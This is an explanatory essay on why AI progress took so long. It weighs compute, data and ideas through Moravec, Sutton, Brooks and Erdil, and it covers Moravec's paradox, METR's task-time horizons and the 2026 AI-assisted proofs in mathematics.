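A method that works in the laboratory can take decades to become practical, even though major improvements may arrive every six months and lead people to expect that customers will get them just as fast. In 1985, Brooks and two researchers in Toulouse independently found a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. Brooks recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that hundreds of people worked on the idea and that it took thirty years to start becoming practical.

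Self-driving cars fit his scheme well, and they have barely begun to change the economy. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

His evidence for software is weaker. He counts from the start of the operating system Unix in 1969, through the creation of Linux, a free system modeled on Unix, in 1991, to Microsoft's adoption of Linux in 2012. But Microsoft sold a rival system and had good reason to adopt Linux late, and many companies were running websites on Linux by the end of the 1990s.

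### Is adoption faster now?

A reader commented under Brooks's essay that these cycles seem to be getting shorter, perhaps taking ten years when they used to take twenty to fifty. Brooks replied, "You are wrong," and said that people had thought the same in all his examples.

Chatbots are some evidence for the reader's view. Google released Gemini, then called Bard, in March 2023. In October 2026 it had 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That took about three and a half years, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's "20 years or more" if deployment means regular use. His figure may still be right for businesses that have to reorganise their work around new software, since user counts don't measure that.

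Waymo grew quickly over the same period, but from a small base. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025. eWeek calculated that at this rate it could reach a million a week by early 2026. In November 2026 it was giving a little over 500,000.

Gemini could spread so fast because its users already had phones and internet connections. Google had to supply computing power, but Waymo has to deliver cars to each new city, clean and charge them, and get permission for them to operate. It also has to move them to where people want them, and in California its cars drove nearly half their miles between July and September without a passenger. People will use a chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time, because they can check the answer or ask again, but they would not get into a car that failed on 3% of its trips. A physical machine therefore has to handle much more of the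 long tail before it can start to spread.

Fast growth could still shorten the wait. Waymo's fleet grew from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026, doubling about once a year. At that pace, it would reach 1% of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States in a little over nine years. If Waymo meets its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and keeps growing at that faster pace, it would take less than five years. A taxi can replace several private cars, so the effect on traffic could come sooner in either case.

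## Was the delay caused by missing ideas, missing computing power or missing data?

For most of the 46 years between Papert's memo and a program that could name the things in ordinary photographs, there was nothing to deploy, so slow deployment can't explain the delay. McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas, while Hans Moravec, a student of his who became a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, thought it lacked computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy considered existing computers fast enough for human-level intelligence and joked that the field was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec had come to disagree in the early 1970s, when he tried to make a computer judge depth from pairs of pictures and found it far too slow.

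If McCarthy was right, breakthroughs should have come soon after new methods, and those methods should have run on existing machines. If Moravec was right, old methods should have started to work as computers got faster, and fields with bigger computers should have been ahead. Others have since argued that programs lacked examples to learn from. If they are right, advances should have followed new collections of data, even when the method was old.

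### Moravec's estimate

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked out how much computing a brain is worth. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did some of the same work. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

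$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). A human brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina. Moravec therefore multiplied by 100,000 and got $10^{14}$ instructions a second, which is 100 million MIPS. He expected $1,000 computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

Multiplying by size is the weakest step. The retina does a simple job over and over, and the rest of the brain may do much more or much less work per cubic centimetre. Moravec's own estimate in the 1980s, based on the number of neurons, was ten times lower. But a tenfold error moves the date by less than six years, because the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold each year for six decades (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

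Moravec was about right on the hardware. Robotics programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, and multiplying that by 1.5 each year gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, in 2028. Graphics chips got close sooner. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022 for about $1,600, can do around 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, but only on work that splits into thousands of parallel pieces.

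A fast computer still needs the right program, and Moravec expected factories to train programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, then copy the results. This was a good guess for the early 2020s. Training Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A computer doing $10^{14}$ operations a second would need more than 250 years for that, but one 1,000 times faster could do it in about three months.

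The resulting model could write fluently but couldn't pick up a cup. Moravec had allowed until about 2050 for machines to match people at hand-eye coordination, so the failure of Figure's robots at nearly half their chores doesn't refute him. But it is evidence that the computing power needed for a skill can be available well before machines have the skill.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec had stronger historical evidence. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, yet AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. In the late 1950s, the few AI centres had some of the largest computers. Later there were more research groups with less money each, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By 1990, a $1,000 personal computer provided 1 MIPS.

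After that, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year. By 1998 programs could recognise continuous speech and read many kinds of print, and Pomerleau and Jochem's minivan had steered itself across the United States. Moravec estimated that tracking a white line took 1 MIPS and following a road took 100. Some programs were limited by speed. They could already find objects in a cluttered bin with 10 MIPS, but they needed about an hour. With 10,000 MIPS they would take under four seconds.

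Chess was the main exception to the thirty-year freeze, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it analysed positions as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer would have. Moravec took this as support for his whole argument, since the field with the most computing power had progressed furthest. However, chess and checkers programs don't have to interpret images, so a vision program with the same hardware might not have done nearly as well.

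### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress stalls, and someone else overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computation. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search outdid attempts to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a DARPA speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods had already beaten programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

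A week later Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. They designed the sliding filters of convolutional networks, chose a suitable network for each problem, and labelled the training pictures. He also thought the networks still lacked some knowledge. One had classified a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because stop signs are red. Computers had trouble recognising colours because the colour a camera records depends heavily on the light. Brooks argued that labelling enough pictures to teach a network about colour would build in knowledge just as much as programming it would. He also called the cost of all this computing unsustainable, especially as chip improvement slowed.

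So far Brooks has been wrong about the cost. The computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and companies have kept paying for it. Brooks and Sutton disagree less about the role of design than they seem to. Sutton accepts that vision networks have convolution built in, and Brooks doesn't want to go back to describing cups in lines and curves. Human design remained essential, but the designs that lasted were mostly ones that helped a program use more computation and examples.

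### Old algorithms and new datasets

In 2016 the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that data had been the real constraint. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, he looked up when researchers published the main algorithm behind each of six famous advances and when the main dataset became available.

| Advance | Age of the algorithm (years) | Age of the dataset (years) |
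|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet names objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. The difference is striking, but it comes from only six cases, which Wissner-Gross chose from the most publicised successes, so datasets that led nowhere were left out. Some of his choices of key ingredient are also doubtful. For Deep Blue he picked a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but its builders mainly credited its speed. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games for the program to play, which is more like a practice ground than a collection of examples.

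The long wait after each algorithm also fits Moravec's explanation. If the same money buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, it buys almost 1,500 times as much after 18 years. People may also assemble a large dataset only when they think computers can handle it, which would make the gap between dataset and breakthrough short whatever had caused the delay.

Wissner-Gross thought that, with the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to write long creative pieces and pass standard exams within a few years. Machines learned to do both, but with much more computing power and a kind of network that researchers published a year after he wrote.

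Face detection is a better example of data making the difference. Around 2001, three algorithms could find faces about equally well without much processing power, but textbooks cover only the one by Paul Viola and Michael Jones. The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros says in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* that the real breakthrough was training the programs on pictures without faces as well as pictures with them.

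### What people still had to invent after 1990

By 1990 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, but they still needed ways to stop the training signal from fading or exploding as it passed through many layers. The winning vision network of 2012 also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on memorised examples. In 1997 researchers introduced the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. In 2017 Google researchers replaced it with the transformer, which can process all the words of a passage in parallel and is the basis of today's language models. Developers then had to work out how to split a computing budget between a larger network and more text, which they got wrong in 2020 and corrected in 2022. They also had to turn text predictors into useful assistants, first by training them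 on people's ratings of their answers and later by rewarding them for solving problems step by step.

Researchers often measure the value of such ideas by how much less computation a new method needs for the same result. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, so ideas seem to have contributed a great deal.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with and without various improvements to find out which ideas had made models more efficient. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

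But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as both networks got more computation. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the gains were

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

where 352 comes from the transformer, 3.7 from the corrected split between network size and text, and 2.6 from everything else. Two ideas therefore account for most of the improvement, and both pay off fully only in large training runs. The figure of 352 is uncertain, because the largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. He is hard on his own work too, and says that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated.

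If efficiency gains depend on size, then some of the progress researchers had credited to new ideas came from computing power. Steven Byrnes gives a simple example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the size of the training runs. The usual method of measuring algorithmic progress would still show algorithms improving every year.

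The figure of 352 also gives a rough idea of how much time the transformer saved. Training budgets were growing about 4.1 times a year, so developers who stuck with the LSTM would have needed a little over four more years of that growth to get the same result. Waiting for cheaper hardware instead of spending more would have taken more than fourteen years.

A study of newer models found an even larger role for computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training computation, which grew about 5,000-fold at the top. Over the same period, methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient. Ideas mattered more for achieving existing abilities with less computation. Among major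 developers, the computation needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50. However, the study starts five years after the transformer appeared, so it can't show how long the lack of it had delayed the field.

Better data may account for much of the remaining gain in efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) trained small language models on different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. The earliest collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while later ones drew on the whole web, with trained filters to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones. They also think many design changes were valuable mainly because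 they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

### The hardware lottery

Moravec counted instructions per second, but the type of chip also matters. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because they need enormous numbers of simple multiplications that can run at the same time, whereas ordinary processors are built to carry out varied instructions one after another and spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Several groups built parallel machines in the 1980s, but many were designed for symbolic AI. The field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logical rules much better than networks.

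The chips that finally worked were graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and animation. Like neural networks, games and animation need many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on the chips. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Luck also helped Brooks's robot-mapping idea of 1985, which became practical at large scale only when deep learning had created a market for cheap graphics chips.

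Hardware may still be influencing which ideas succeed. Chip designers now optimise for the networks that companies already use. Hooker describes the capsule network, an unusual vision design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about possible rivals to the transformer. This is hard to test because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done on chips designed for them. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write software for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them.

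### Long waits in the rest of computing

Long delays between research and results are common in computing, including outside AI. Since 1995 the US National Academies have published charts, nicknamed "tire tracks", that trace research to the industries that grew out of it. The version in the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) marks university research, company research, the first important products, and the point where an industry passes $1 billion a year. The report concludes that products of the time depended on investments made more than four decades earlier. In *Lessons from the "Tire Tracks Diagram"* (2004), the computer scientist Ed Lazowska puts the typical time from an idea to a billion-dollar industry at 10 to 15 years.

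These figures differ partly because it is hard to say when an idea begins. The charts also include only research that succeeded, and they come from reports that argue for more research funding. Still, the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) offers a useful comparison. In the 1960s companies developed virtual machines, which let many people share one computer as if each had their own. Academics reinvented them in the 1990s for a different purpose, and they became a foundation of cloud computing. That idea took more than thirty years even though it needed no training data or theory of intelligence. Some of the delay in AI may therefore be the ordinary wait for other technology and a market to develop.

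### How far the causes can be separated

The causes of the delay are easiest to separate for the vision result of 2012. Training the winning network took roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. A good workstation of the mid-1990s, at 100 MIPS, would have needed more than 150 years. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could in principle have finished in about two days, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would tie one up for AI. A researcher with access to one would still have had no ImageNet, because the web had far fewer photographs and there was no large online workforce to sort them. So in the 1990s the lack of either computing power or data would have been enough to prevent the result. Missing ideas seem to have mattered less, since the basic design dated from 1989.

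For language, the web provided plenty of text by the early 2000s, which leaves computing power and ideas as possible causes. They are hard to separate because each affected the other. Researchers can't easily discover that a method works best at large scale until they can run large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that they may have developed such methods because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found better ways to train small models instead. It therefore makes more sense to ask what was scarcest at a given time than to divide the credit into exact percentages. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 network, thinks that what is scarcest changes over time. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling,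 and expects another age of research from 2026.

Robot hands seem to lack data more than computing power, judging by how much human video helped Figure's robots. But if Brooks is right about touch, the missing data can't exist until someone invents a good way to record it.

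## Are tasks that people find easy really the hard ones for machines?

Computers played respectable checkers by 1960, but robots still can't reliably pick up toys from a living-room floor. Moravec, who blamed slow progress on weak hardware, also noticed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving around.

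Gurevich and Blass (2024), in *On logic and generative AI*, reprint the passage, which starts with some gossip. In the early 1970s, Moravec recalls, some people who had written successful reasoning programs suspected that robots did badly because less able researchers worked on them. Moravec thought the tasks themselves were harder, and he explained this by evolution. His argument goes roughly like this:

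1. Animals have competed for food, space and mates for about a billion years, and the winner was often the one that most quickly turned unclear perceptions into the right action.
2. Natural selection has therefore had about a billion years to improve the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so it has had one ten-thousandth of that time.
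3. The longer natural selection has worked on a skill, the better people are at it, and the harder it is to build a machine that matches them.
4. People use their oldest skills mostly without awareness, so those skills feel easy.
5. Skills that feel easy therefore tend to be hard to build, while abstract thought feels hard but is "not all that intrinsically difficult".

The third step is the weakest. Communication is very old, for example, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. The conclusion about abstract thought also goes too far. If people are bad at reasoning because it is new to them, a machine doesn't have to be very good at it to beat them, but reasoning could still be hard. Gurevich and Blass's article is a dialogue with an imaginary student, who makes the same complaint.

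### Why the size of the genome matters

The communication example comes from *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), written when Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI. He thought Moravec's idea had merit and tried to work out which evolutionarily old skills should be hard for machines to copy, and why.

Erdil first compares how much information the brain and the genome store. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If recording the strength of each one takes a byte, that makes 100 million megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and Erdil puts it at 400 megabytes, though 750 is a better figure because each pair is one of four kinds, which takes two bits. Even using the larger figure, the brain holds more than 130,000 times as much information as the genome, and part of the genome is the same in plants.

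So genes can't list the strengths of the connections. They have room for the general layout of the brain, the rules by which it learns, and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. On this view evolution did not train the brain in the way that engineers train a network. It did the engineers' job of designing the network and the training procedure. (The instincts can include quite a lot, since a newborn foal walks within hours.)

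Erdil then compares the brain's learning with a machine's. If each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain does the equivalent of $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ operations a second. The lower figure is the same as Moravec's estimate. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so growing up takes

$$10^{14} \times 10^{9} = 10^{23} \quad\text{to}\quad 10^{16} \times 10^{9} = 10^{25}$$

operations. The training of Llama 2 70B falls inside that range, and newer models use more computation and far more data than any person gets. If they learned as efficiently as people, Erdil argues, they would already be superhuman at everything. The brain must therefore have better learning methods, at least for some tasks.

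He expects evolution to have found those methods only for skills, such as seeing and moving, that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. Both conditions matter because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is a matter of life and death for bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. General reasoning is valuable but too new. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage while the rest of the species is bad at it.

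Erdil argues that these skills look easy because people hardly differ in them. When a skill matters enough, natural selection leaves everyone with a good version. He says that genes don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, while one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they aren't impressed when someone pulls a key out of a full pocket, which almost anyone can do.

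This gives him a rough way to predict automation. Machines should take over a task earlier if the best people are far better at it than the typical person after the same amount of training, and if a machine can learn from much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

| Work | When Erdil expected automation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Earlier | New skill, large gaps between researchers, but little good data |
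| Software engineering | Earlier | New skill, large gaps, plenty of public code |
| Writing novels, composing music, digital art | Earlier | Large gaps, plenty of examples |
| Parts of senior management | Earlier, as help for managers | New skill, very large gaps, but scarce data, and social and legal reasons to keep a person in the job |
| Car repair, plumbing, surgery | Later | Demanding perception and dexterity |

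Erdil didn't rank the kinds of work he expected to be automated earlier against each other. A job won't necessarily be automated late just because it's done in person. He thinks teachers and pharmacists need little complex perception or movement, so he doesn't group them with plumbers.

Differences in practice weaken the argument from small differences. Nearly everyone has walked and picked things up every day since infancy, while few have spent as much time on mathematics. Erdil says the comparison should be between people with equal training, but for walking there are no untrained adults to compare. In dexterous skills that only some people practise, such as playing the violin, the gap between the best and the typical person is enormous. So people may seem similarly good at handling everyday objects partly because they have all had the same training.

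### The tasks that researchers leave out

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody ever tested the paradox, although AI researchers constantly repeat it as a fact. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and see whether the ratings go in opposite directions. He thinks the trouble is in choosing the sample. These are some of his examples:

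| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and nobody writes about it. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that look hopeless for both. They are interested in soccer, because people show that it is possible, and in web search, because it makes people more productive. If they discuss only tasks like these, which are hard for people or for machines but not for both, human and machine difficulty will seem to be opposites.

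Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose the world contains 100 tasks of each of the four kinds. Knowing that a task is easy for people then tells you nothing about machines, and the correlation is 0. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ratings always agree, and −1 that they never do.) Now suppose researchers keep only 10 of the tasks that are easy for both and 10 of those that are hard for both, along with all 200 of the others. Half of the remaining 220 tasks are still easy for people and half are easy for machines. In an evenly balanced table like this, the correlation is the share of tasks where the ratings agree minus the share where they disagree:

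$$\frac{20}{220} - \frac{200}{220} \approx -0.82$$

That looks like powerful evidence for Moravec's paradox, although the full set of tasks shows no pattern at all.

So selection could produce the whole effect, but the calculation doesn't show that it did. Nobody has a list of all possible tasks, and it isn't clear how to count them. Driving, for example, could count as one task or ten thousand. Moravec's claim was also narrower, because he compared perception and movement with formal reasoning, and researchers were working on both. Selection doesn't explain why they had a program for school geometry within a few years but took 46 years to get from Papert's memo to programs that could name the objects in ordinary photographs.

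Narayanan has a better reply to the narrower claim. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised, such as one from the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks, worked in tiny worlds with a complete set of rules. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which is supposed to be one of the hard skills. If so, reasoning was easy for machines only in worlds simple enough not to need common sense. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a single skill. He suggests that machines may be limited by a lack of "verifiers", which are ways to check an answer immediately and accurately. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments. He also suggests that AI can't quickly become superhuman at medicine because it is limited by what people know about medicine.

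### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has now run something like the test Narayanan asked for, within one field. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a task an AI can complete, using 170 tasks mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. METR hired skilled professionals and timed more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. Another is to make a program for testing share trades run faster, which takes eight hours. AI models then tried each task about eight times.

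The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly 50%. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. With $\beta = 0.6$, roughly METR's average, its predicted chance on a 220-minute task is $1/(1 + e^{0.6})$, or 35%. Its predicted chance is 80% on a task of about 22 minutes, a fifth of its horizon.

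The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents that succeed at a task usually finish it several times faster than people do.

Among these tasks, the ones that were harder for people were generally harder for machines too. The models' average success fell as human time rose, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in that success. If Moravec's paradox held within software, success should have risen with human time.

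The likely reason is that a longer task has more steps, and each is another chance to fail, as in the calculation of twenty steps at 97%. Length matters much less when it doesn't add steps, as with the questions about videos in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of half an hour to an hour. That drop is small for such a difference in length, presumably because each question still needs only a few facts. The price clients paid for freelance programming jobs didn't predict success either.

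The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length made tasks hardly any harder for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

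Time horizons have nevertheless grown quickly. GPT-2's was 2 seconds in 2019. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly every task in METR's test. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

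Across different kinds of work, the time a task takes people is a much poorer guide to how hard it is for machines. In March 2025 the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on scientific questions, competition mathematics and programming, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. On one of these computer-use tests, the developers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, the sort of trouble Moravec would have expected. But models also did badly on a similar test where they could read the web page as text. Their computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as their programming horizons, but were roughly two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every 3 months for competition mathematics.

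For some tasks, the time people need doesn't predict how hard the task is for AI. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, which people do quickly and AI agents often couldn't do. METR's set contains hardly any of these tasks. It is also a selected sample, in which every task is self-contained and comes with a program to score the result. The strong correlation therefore holds for one kind of work, and we can't use it to judge whether a two-minute manual job is easier for a machine than a two-hour job at a keyboard, though at the moment the manual job usually isn't easier.

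### Research mathematics in 2026

Anyone filling in Narayanan's table in January 2026 would have put the Riemann hypothesis among the tasks that are hard for everyone. It concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. If the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is true, it limits how far off that estimate can be.

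AI systems reached the Riemann hypothesis after several easier, though still very hard, problems, which De Toffoli and Duede list in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Hundreds more results followed in October, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

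OpenAI showed that the fluid equations can produce infinite speeds if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. Mathematicians still dispute how much of the credit belongs to people. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result that needs no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as stronger than OpenAI's.

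Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed it. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The volunteers checked four things:

- The Lean version of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had gone over it.
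- The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
- The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
- Each step is valid. Several independent checking programs agreed, and two of those come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so few people could have checked it by reading. On the same day, a mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in that draft.

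The proof was also less automatic than the code suggests. Torres cites a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's 377 October results, most of which came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started the search in a simpler mathematical setting and steered it towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) describes this as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of human thinking.

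One of the October results bears on another of Narayanan's examples, "NP-complete" problems. He wrote that there are strong mathematical reasons to think these will always be hard for AI. You can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but nobody has a quick general method for finding one. A standard example is 3-SAT, in which you look for a setting of $n$ switches that meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three switches. Trying all the settings takes up to $2^n$ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

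That removes one reason for pessimism but doesn't make these problems easy. A method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, for instance, would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 switches it would still take $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$. It is still unknown whether any method is fast in the usual sense, which is the P versus NP question. Narayanan also wrote that serious AI researchers tend to work on easier, approximate versions of NP-complete problems, but that is no longer a safe generalisation. The year's mathematical results don't apply to his other examples, such as share prices and undeciphered scripts.

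### Evolution or automatic checking

A machine helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before any machine could reliably tidy a living room, which seems to support Moravec. Erdil also deserves credit for predicting in 2024 that mathematics would be among the earlier tasks and plumbing among the later ones. But if abstract thought isn't very difficult, it is odd that research mathematics took seventy years. Machines could prove school geometry in the late 1950s, beat the world chess champion in 1997, name objects in photographs in 2012, write fluently by the early 2020s, and do research mathematics of this quality in 2026. If difficulty depended only on evolutionary age, machines should have learned to name objects in photographs after they learned to write and do research mathematics.

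Erdil could answer that a machine can make up for worse learning methods with more data. That answer fits writing, because language models are trained on far more text than any person could read, but it fits photographs less well. Looking at each of the 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures for one second would take 333 hours, whereas a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, according to a figure from Yann LeCun that Gurevich and Blass quote. The pictures did have labels, however, and naming objects is only a small part of what a child learns to do with its eyes.

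The rival explanation is that machines improve fastest where they have plenty of data or an easy, automatic way to check answers. Mathematics written in Lean is close to ideal because a model can try a problem thousands of times and a program can check every attempt. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, works in much the same way for code that has to pass a test.

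Both explanations predict fast progress on proofs and slow progress on handling unfamiliar objects, so we can't use those tasks to decide between the explanations. Tasks that are old but easy to mark, or new but hard to mark, are more useful tests.

| Task | Age of the skill | Automatic marking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and programs | New | Cheap and exact | Rapid progress |
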